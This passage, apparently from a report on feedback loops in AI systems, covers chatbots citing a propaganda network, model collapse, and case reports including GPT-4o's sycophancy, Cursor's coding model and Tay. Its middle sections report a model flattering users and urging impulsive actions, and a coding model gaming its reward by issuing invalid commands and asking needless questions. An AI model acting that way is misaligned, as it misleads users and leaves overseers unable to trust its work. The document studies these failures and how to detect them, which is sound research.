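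In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation based on data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever else is available. If a chatbot cites Pravda only on such topics, they argue, the gap in coverage is a more likely cause than a successful campaign to manipulate the model.

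| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 15 false stories the network spread from April 2022 to February 2025 | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on details found only in Pravda stories |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, each asked four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33% | 5% |
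| Linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The 34 answers that cited Pravda fit the data-void explanation. Twenty came from the five questions about obscure details and 14 from NewsGuard's questions, which Alyukov and colleagues also consider very specific. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About a third of the others were still harmful because they presented the Pravda story as one of several conflicting reports.

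Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. This and the different choice of chatbots could each explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Their own sample of 416 is also limited, since it consists of only 13 questions asked 32 times each.

An audit that counts only citations can also miss the chatbot that most often supports false claims. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, but Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims.

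The two explanations are compatible. Someone who wanted chatbots to find a false story would do best to write about a subject that nobody else covers, and the results would look just like those of Alyukov and colleagues, who acknowledge that people may create data voids artificially. Maristany de las Casas (2025) suggests in *Talking points* that hostile states may be targeting data voids. The study by Alyukov and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the network had not broadly changed chatbots' answers by April 2025, but weak evidence about what the network's owners intend.

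The dispute also mixes two ways a web page can affect a chatbot's answers: the model may find the page when it searches, or developers may have trained it on a copy. "Grooming" originally referred to the second, but a citation is evidence only of the first. Some developers take precautions anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that the network's sites were removed from the model's training data.

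Both explanations imply that chatbots will do worse where reliable pages are scarce. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found this pattern in a working paper, according to NPR. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

### When a model trains on its own output

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out when a bias that returns through training data keeps growing and when it stays within limits. In their main example, software tags photos of female health workers that don't show whether each is a doctor or a nurse. People have already tagged two thirds of a set of these photos "nurse", so software that always chooses the most likely tag will label every similar new photo "nurse". Once it has tagged as many photos as people did, the share tagged "nurse" in the data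 will have risen from 67% to 83%.

Software that instead labels a random two thirds of new photos "nurse" leaves the share at 67%, but it labels only 56% of photos correctly, compared with 67% for software that labels every photo "nurse".

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method faithful if a model's outputs are about as biased as the data it learned from. Let δ be the largest gap between the two. In each round, people add m new examples and the model adds k. If δ does not grow as the data set grows, then however many rounds there are, the model's bias will differ from that of the original human data by at most

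δ × (m + k) / m

With a gap of one percentage point, the limit is two points if the model supplies half of the new examples and five points if it supplies 80%. If people stop adding examples, m is zero and there is no limit.

In one experiment, half of the original pictures showed dogs, and a model labelled 80% of the new pictures. The share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Its overall accuracy also improved because it had more data, so an operator who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the growing bias.

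A model that labelled people in photos of activities such as cooking did much worse. For activities where the human labels were 70% female, the first model's labels were already 90% female, and after 16 rounds they reached 97%. Labels for male-dominated activities became more male. With δ at about 20 points and 80% of new labels coming from the model, the formula's limit on the shift is 100 points, which is too high to rule out any shift.

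The third experiment used GPT-2, a small language model. When the model searched for the most likely wording, its text became more repetitive, and the average number of quotation marks per passage rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it chose words partly at random, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The text produced by searching for the most likely wording also became less toxic, moving further below the level in the human text, so a growing bias can look like an improvement.

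The same choice arises when web pages disagree. If two thirds of pages give one account of an event, a chatbot that always repeats that account adds only to the majority, while one that reports the disagreement helps to preserve it. But Taori and Hashimoto assume that there is only one model, that all its outputs enter the data, and that its share of new data stays constant. On the real web, people choose which answers to post, which could filter out errors or favour the most striking ones.

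### What the "knowledge collapse" study measured

Repeating the majority view also reduces the range of information people see. In autumn 2026, several news reports warned of "knowledge collapse", a narrowing of the ideas available to society. *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026) used the phrase "vicious cycle" in its headline.

The research behind these reports is less alarming. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 language models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics and extracted 70 million claims from the responses. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of different claims, a measure that gives little weight to rare ones. For example, two equally common claims count as 2, but two claims that make up 90% and 10% of the total count as about 1.4.

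Diversity had generally increased over three years in every family of models except Qwen, but it was still lower than in the top 40 Google results. Those results had an average score of 3,110, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, making it 15.7% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives this figure as 18.7%, which is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5.

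Wright and colleagues did not test whether AI output narrows the web or later models, so the "vicious cycle" is only a possible consequence. Their measure also counts false claims toward diversity. Few people read 40 search results, so the comparison describes what a whole population might see rather than what one person would see.

Giving models search results raised their average diversity score from about 940 to 1,600. Topics about the United States gained more than those about many other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate search collections. How soon that happens depends partly on how search software ranks pages. If a third of the relevant pages are AI-written and the software treats all pages alike, a third of what a chatbot reads will be AI-written. If the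 software is twice as likely to pick an AI-written page as a human-written one, the proportion rises to half.

Hodel and West (2025) did run a cycle in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, though with very small models. They divided Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model, trained each copy on its share, and had all the copies generate new text. They then pooled and shuffled this text, divided it again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text.

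A single model trained on all the data did best at first but soon got worse. A group of four did best on average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little data, but it improved over time. Hodel and West suggest that models with different training can correct one another's errors.

In the main experiment, generated text replaced all the human text after the first round, which is harsher than the real web, where old pages remain. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real Wikipedia text in each round slowed the decline, though using several models made more difference. The decline of a single-model system was worse with larger models. But the largest model had only 350 million parameters, so the best number of models in this experiment is weak evidence of how many AI companies the web needs.

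## Case reports of live systems that learned the wrong lesson

Outside auditors can see a chatbot's answers, but the company that runs it also has the training data, the test results and a record of who decided what. Some of this becomes public when a company explains a failure or an employee leaks documents.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

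Late in training, several reward signals score each of the model's replies, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. It isn't entirely clear how new the use of ratings was, because the first account describes them as a regular part of shaping the model. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had not used them as an additional reward before.

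OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This could happen even if each change looked good by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. The honest reply has the higher combined score until ratings make up more than 40% of the weight. If three changes each shift 15% of the weight to ratings, the flattering reply scores higher only when all three are combined.

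The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

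In OpenAI's tests before the release, the model had generally done well on standard test questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back every day. But OpenAI judged the model in this trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded, so the trial was a poor check on whether the training had gone wrong. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it.

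Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the model because of its good results with users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

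The release finished on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining right away. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If the reward for ratings was first introduced in April, it cannot explain the March version's sycophancy, so something else in the training must have contributed, perhaps the example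 answers that developers choose.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give early feedback. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop training on ratings. The new weighting might reduce the reward for momentary flattery, though users who enjoy being flattered for months would still count as satisfied.

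The company was much surer of what happened than of why.

| Statement | How sure OpenAI was |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on users' ratings | Stated as fact |
| The new model was noticeably more sycophantic | Stated as fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal | "We believe" |
| Users' ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, no evidence of a broad effect |

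The Times reports a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions with and without the new signal. Meta's researchers made a similar comparison when they varied the weight on heart emojis.

People rated ChatGPT's replies and OpenAI used those ratings to train the next version, which created a feedback loop. The public evidence covers only one cycle of it, because OpenAI withdrew the model before anyone could see whether ratings of its flattering replies would make a later version worse.

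Staff decisions may have formed a second loop. Engineers narrowed many versions of the update to a handful, and OpenAI released the one that users preferred and returned to most. Choosing versions this way can favour flattery even if no single reward signal does. The pressure continued after the rollback. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

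The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of them died. The faulty April version was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of a problem that lasted for months. The cases also do not show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

### A habit that was easy to count

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the problem to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the data sets the company checked, this signal tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned the creatures.

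OpenAI reused the model's own replies as examples in later training. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions as in replies with them.

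After complaints about the model's overfamiliar manner, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed its mentions of creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. Mentions rose a second time with GPT-5.4, which led OpenAI to find the cause. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them.

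The evidence for a loop is stronger here than for GPT-4o. OpenAI identified the reward, measured the spread and found many examples of the words in the data used to train GPT-5.5. It did not report training a model without the reused replies, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the habit. The loop also ran without user ratings. The habit was easier to investigate than flattery because it can be found by searching for a word such as "goblin".

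### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook took years to correct a metric that its own researchers had criticised within months. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour posts that lead to conversations. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) presented this as a way to connect people with friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), reported from internal documents that the company was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017.

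The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave points to each kind of response. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* quotes an internal note that lists the point values at launch.

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as love or angry), or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

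Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for some replies to invitations, but the other values match. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only through a shared group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Before those adjustments, a post with 200 likes would get 200 points, while one with 20 likes, ten angry reactions and ten significant comments would get 370, even if every comment attacked the person who posted it.

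Facebook set these values in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The company was therefore trying to create a reinforcing loop in which responses from friends would encourage people to post.

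The feedback data were users' comments, reactions and reshares. Publishers and political parties could also see which of their posts did well. In an email to Facebook in autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

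Facebook's researchers noticed the problem through such complaints, user surveys and their own analysis. In the summer of 2018, many surveyed users felt that their feeds had got worse. The researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2019 the researchers found angry reactions to be much more frequent on false or low-quality posts about politics and health. Facebook's usual remedy for a bad post was to cut its ranking score in half. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed after the cut.

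Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction from five points to four in 2018, then to 1.5, and to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. The company adjusted other weights in the same period, which may explain part of the improvement. In spring 2020 it also removed the boost that political and health posts got when they were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. When staff proposed extending this to other topics, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, the metric whose effects the change was meant to correct.

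The attention to anger can be misleading because, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out, Facebook gave the same extra weight to all five new emojis. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied under 2% of the points from those three buttons. They could matter a great deal for a particular post, but comments and reshares probably did more to shape the feed as a whole.

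Facebook rejected the Journal's account of its motives. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company said that research on well-being had largely driven the 2018 change. It conceded that users had become more likely to see extreme posts from people they know, but argued that one platform's ranking could not explain polarization across society, which in America began decades before social media. That is a reasonable answer to a broader accusation, but it leaves open whether the ranking rewarded hostile posts and so encouraged people to write more of them.

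Facebook's own data support the first half of that loop, from ranking to hostile posts, well, but the evidence for the second half is mostly what publishers and parties said about themselves. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, and a party has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning. The Journal also cites a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking. Facebook's experiments with extra likes and comments are better evidence that responses affect posting, though they tested how much people post, not how hostile their posts are.

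The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that court documents made public in 2026 include a 2016 email stating that Instagram's overall goal was "teen time spent". The email, now an exhibit in a trial in Oakland, confirms that the company pursued another proxy metric, but it predates MSI and is not evidence of what any ranking system learned.

### A coding assistant that asked instead of editing

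Cursor's coding model learned to issue invalid commands to avoid bad scores. Part of its reward also depended on its edits to users' code, and the feedback data were users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

Suppose a good edit earns one point, a bad edit loses one, and a question earns nothing. On a task where the model succeeds 30% of the time, editing loses 0.4 points on average, so asking scores better even if the request was perfectly clear. Asking also leads to selective observation, because the user has no edit to judge.

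Staff monitoring the model saw the share of replies with edits fall, and changed the reward to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues say the share would otherwise have dropped sharply. The evidence for a loop is fairly direct, since users' reactions to each version train the next one. However, the company has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the faulty reward. The same training also improved the product. In live tests, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code.

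Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each trick a model tries reveals a flaw that developers can fix. This helped Cursor because its staff were already tracking edits. OpenAI got no such warning from GPT-4o's trial users because they liked the faulty model.

### Tay as a borderline case

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to hold entertaining conversations with the public and learn from them. Some users coordinated to send it racist and abusive messages, and Tay publicly posted similar material, in many cases because a user had told it to repeat a phrase. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

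Most of Tay's offensive behaviour looks like deliberate poisoning, because the attackers chose what to teach it and repeating a phrase on command requires no learning. Tay's first offensive posts probably also encouraged more people to join in, which would be a feedback loop, but the public record does not show how much of its behaviour came from that.

### What gets reported

Companies usually write these accounts themselves and choose what to include. OpenAI published its longer explanation of the GPT-4o update a week after the release and called its view of the causes an "early assessment". It had not planned to announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Outsiders might never have learned that testers had doubts if there had been no public complaints.

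Leaks have a different bias. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, points out that whistleblowers disclose documents that contradict a company's public statements, and that excerpts leave out context, probably including the views of staff who disagreed. Some leaked documents also remain unpublished. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, released parts two, four and five of an internal series about MSI but withheld parts one and three as too sensitive. Reporters who had the documents can also give different impressions. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on Facebook declined after the 2018 change, while Metz cites an internal note that found people spent more time on their News Feeds. Both could be true if the figures cover different periods or measures.

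The failures that become public are also unusually easy to see. Millions of people could compare examples of ChatGPT's flattery within hours, but an applicant wrongly refused by a lender's model sees only that one decision. Companies have little reason to write about errors they fixed before anyone noticed. We therefore cannot use case reports to estimate how common such loops are, or what share of them companies catch in time.

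## Detecting a feedback loop in a running system

Cursor's staff were already counting edits, which is how they caught their model avoiding them, and OpenAI found the goblins after complaints about its model's manner. A company that wants to look for feedback loops more systematically has to find out whether its data would have been different if the system had acted differently, which the usual monitoring tools do not test.

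### What ordinary monitoring misses

Operators commonly check whether incoming data have changed and whether predictions still match outcomes. A drift alarm makes the first check by comparing recent data with older data, but it can't distinguish a recession from a feedback loop. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, point out that changes with very different causes can look alike in the data. Suppose a hospital begins to receive sicker patients, who are more likely to get a certain treatment and less likely to recover. The link between treatment and recovery then changes in the records, although the treatment works as well as before. If nobody recorded how sick the patients were, an operator can't tell from the data alone why the link changed.

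Accuracy checks can mislead, because a loop may bring outcomes closer to predictions, as in the theorem on shrinking errors. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested two standard methods for detecting change on artificial data in which certain predictions made similar cases more common. ADWIN, which they used to monitor the data, detected all but the weakest loops when the model caused them, but it would also have reacted to unrelated changes. DDM, which monitors the error rate, missed every loop because the errors did not increase.

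Both kinds of alarm also stop once a loop has stabilized, as with the video whose predicted and actual viewing times both settled at 20 minutes. Despite such problems, van Amsterdam and colleagues find that American and European guidance on medical AI still focuses mainly on monitoring predictive performance.

An operator can identify the cause by deliberately varying the system's output. Gower-Winter and colleagues divide cases into groups by one of their features, give each group a fixed prediction regardless of the truth, and swap the predictions at regular intervals. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it gets a particular prediction, the predictions are probably responsible. The researchers added artificial loops to real data on loans and water quality, and the method found nearly all of them except the weakest. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions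 were fraudulent, and in some experiments without any loop it raised a false alarm up to 20% of the time. It also requires giving some people predictions known to be wrong.

### Adding a little noise to predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of software that predicts which search results are news, partly from clicks. When the search engine features those results, they can get more clicks, which can raise the software's later predictions. Switching the software off would reveal this loop, but other parts of a large system may depend on it. The paper's method, developed for a search engine, is less disruptive because it makes only a small random change to each prediction.

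Their method has four steps:

1. Compute today's prediction for each case.
2. Add a small random number to it, publish the result, and keep a record of the random number.
3. Compute the next prediction for the same case.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the next predictions to the recorded random numbers.

The slope of the line, β, is the strength of the feedback. If β is 0.05, raising a published prediction by one unit raises the next one by 0.05. Without feedback the true slope is zero, because the random numbers are unrelated to everything else that might change the next prediction. The formulas are

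estimated β = covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise)

standard error = s / (σ × √n)

Here n is the number of cases, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the standard deviation of the next predictions. Today's prediction usually explains much of the next one, so Wager and colleagues first subtract the part it explains. This leaves only the unexplained spread in s, which makes the estimate more precise.

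Suppose the unexplained spread is 0.5, the noise is 0.1, and there are 100,000 cases. The standard error is then 0.5 / (0.1 × 316), or about 0.016. A feedback strength of 0.05 is about three times as large, so a test at the 5% significance level would detect it in almost nine out of ten experiments. If the operator skipped the subtraction and the full spread were 2, the standard error would be 0.063 and the test would probably miss the feedback. Halving the noise to disturb users less would require four times as many cases for the same precision.

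In the pilot study, Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 records from the logs of a working classifier, used half to fit the model, and added artificial feedback to the other half with about six rules. For example, if a prediction was positive and a certain feature was already high, they raised that feature in the next period. The method recovered the approximate shape of this feedback, which suggests that it can work on realistic data. The study did not look for a natural loop, so it is not evidence that the search engine had one.

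The method cannot detect an effect that is the same for every case. If publishing a prediction, whatever its value, raised the next one by two units, the line would still be flat. The method also treats the model as fixed. When a loop runs through retraining, a change in one user's clicks can slightly alter the predictions for everyone, so little of the effect may appear in that user's own next prediction.

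### Assigning predictions at random before launch

Before a model goes into use, an operator can test whether predictions influence outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning each case a "yes" or "no" prediction by coin toss, acting on it, and comparing the two groups' outcomes. A real model's predictions would not work for this test, because the model is designed to separate cases whose outcomes would differ anyway.

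If a and b are the shares of the two groups that have the outcome, the number of cases needed in each group at the 5% significance level is roughly

n = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

This gives 48 cases per group for shares of 40% and 60%, and about 1,880 for shares of 10% and 12%. With that many cases, an operator has only about an even chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance would require about twice as many.

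Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the placement as a prediction. Placement affected clicks in the men's section (P = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (P = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was tiny, and tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. The method tests only the step from output to outcome, so it does not show whether those clicks changed what the site displayed later.

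A comparison of totals can also miss real effects. If a "yes" prediction helps half the people and harms the other half equally, the two groups will have the same average outcome. In medicine, choosing treatment at random could also be dangerous. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if a subtle effect is possible and such a test would be too costly or unethical, deploying a model may be inappropriate unless there is another way to check for the effect.

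### Holdout groups and how they leak

A company can more often justify withholding a system from some people than giving them random predictions. If it doesn't compare people with and without the system, it may greatly overestimate the system's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes earlier estimates that recommenders generate 10% to 30% of websites' activity and revenue, based on the share that came from clicks on recommendations. But someone buying winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

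*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women with high scores to lower their risk. For women in a holdout group, nobody would calculate the score, and doctors would follow the best practice available without it. Suppose that 20% of women with certain test results develop pre-eclampsia in the holdout group, against 8% of similar women outside it. The gap measures the benefit of using the score. It also shows that a new score trained only on women outside the holdout group would understate the risk without aspirin.

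The holdout has to be set up in advance. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that women who received a score but no treatment cannot replace it, because the score may be why their doctors did not treat them. Women in the holdout lose the score's benefit, but the researchers argue that having no holdout can be worse, because an inaccurate new score would affect everyone. Under their assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout strategy grows in proportion to the population raised to the power 2/3. With 1,000 times as many patients, the total cost is 100 times as large, so the cost per patient falls by 90%.

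A gap between the groups shows that the system affects people, but a feedback loop also requires that effect to change the model when it is retrained. To check for this, an operator could train one copy of the model on each group's data and compare the two copies' predictions for the same new cases.

Holdout comparisons are inaccurate when the two groups influence each other. Suppose a music service recommends a song to most users, and 30% of them play it. Some of their friends in the holdout group hear about it, and 15% of the holdout group play it. If only 5% of people would have played it without any recommendations, the real effect is 25 percentage points, but the comparison shows 15.

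Competition can cause the opposite error. Suppose two equally large groups want 100 discounted hotel rooms and would each book 50 without a recommender. A recommender helps one group find the rooms sooner, so that group books 80 and leaves 20 for the holdout group. Comparing the groups makes it appear that the recommender quadrupled bookings, but the total is still 100.

Assigning whole towns or hospitals to each group limits this kind of leakage, but it makes the results less precise because people in the same place tend to be alike. Suppose a company tests 10,000 users in 20 towns of 500, and 2% of the variation in their behaviour is between towns. The test provides about as much information as one with 910 unrelated people. A holdout measures the full effect only if its members never used the system. People who switched off X's algorithm, for example, still followed much the same accounts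 as before.

### Recording the chance of every choice

If a recommender makes some of its choices at random, its operator can learn about alternatives without a separate holdout group. The operator has to record the probability of each choice at the time, then divide each result by that probability so that results from unlikely choices count for more.

Suppose an app shows one of two videos on each of 1,000 visits, half by teenagers and half by adults. It shows video A to 90% of the teenagers and 10% of the adults. Teenagers click 20% of the time and adults 4%, whichever video they see, so the two videos appeal equally to each group.

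| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to teenagers | 450 times | 50 times |
| Clicks by teenagers | 90 | 10 |
| Shown to adults | 50 times | 450 times |
| Clicks by adults | 2 | 18 |
| Recorded click rate | 18.4% | 5.6% |
| Reweighted clicks | 90/0.9 + 2/0.1 = 120 | 10/0.1 + 18/0.9 = 120 |

The recorded click rates make video A look more than three times as popular as the other video. An app that ranked videos by these rates would show A to more people, although A's lead comes entirely from the app's own earlier choices. The correct estimate from the reweighted figures is that either video would get 120 clicks if the app showed it on every visit.

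The correction makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. Each click by an adult on video A counts as ten, so two extra clicks would raise the estimate from 120 to 140. If the app never showed video A to adults, the probability would be zero and the calculation would be impossible. The log would contain no evidence of whether adults like the video. A lender has the same problem with any kind of applicant it always refuses, unless it approves a few at random and accepts some losses.

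Reweighting also corrects only for which option each person saw, so it cannot undo an earlier change in that person's tastes. In hospitals, doctors do not record a probability when they decide on treatment, so researchers have to estimate it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes difficulties with this approach and proposes performance measures that do not depend on those probabilities, but these measures require assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat.

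### Simulating years of use

Some loops would do serious damage before a live test could reveal them. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to look for them while a system is still being designed. The developer lists the design choices, such as the type of model, along with uncertain facts about the world, such as how much a default lowers a credit score. The program simulates many possible futures for each combination and measures how unfairness changes. It then fits a regression to find which choices and facts affect unfairness most.

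| System | Combinations | Measure of unfairness | Average change | Most influential factor (share of variation explained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | Gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants | Up 3.2 percentage points | Lending policy (77%) |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Gap in average score between men and women | From 0.25% to 2.86% | Type of model (97%) |
| Predictive policing | 105 | Uneven allocation of police between districts | From 0.74% to 21.5% | Share of crime found outside hot spots (69%) |

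In the lending case, a policy that maximised the bank's profit led to less unfairness in the long run than one that gave applicants who would repay the same chance of approval in every group. This agrees with earlier theoretical work. One possible reason is that a policy meant to help a disadvantaged group can approve more loans that members of that group fail to repay, which lowers their credit scores.

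The program doesn't need to try every combination. For lending, trying 135 of the 768 combinations gave almost the same ranking of factors as trying them all, and cut the computing time from 2.3 hours to 24 minutes.

She and colleagues did not check the results against real systems, which they say would be very difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they found that the lending and policing results agreed with earlier mathematical models. This is modest support, because the simulations make many of the same assumptions as those models. The shares in the table also depend on which values the researchers tried. FairSense is therefore most useful for deciding what to measure after launch. In the policing case, a city would want to measure how much crime its officers miss outside the predicted hot spots.

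### Audits from outside the company

Researchers without access to a company's systems can create test accounts or ask people to share records of what they saw and did. They can make every test account follow exactly the same steps, but real users may not behave that way. Shared records describe real behaviour, but they don't show what the same people would have watched without the recommender.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans on a panel run by the research company Nielsen, they selected 125 viewing histories, 32 mostly centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then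 watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage.

The accounts that followed recommendations generally watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. The difference did not steadily grow or shrink over the 60 videos. This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender would not by itself lead a typical viewer of far-right videos to more extreme ones.

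In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to centrist videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. The homepage took longer to adjust for accounts with a longer far-right history.

The study does not rule out a feedback loop between YouTube and its users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between what a real person watched and what the automated accounts watched to the person's own preference, but earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference. The automated accounts also did not choose videos as people do. Someone who always picked the most extreme of 30 suggestions might reach quite different videos from an account that picked one at random. The researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days and used only desktop records,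 and their results apply only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

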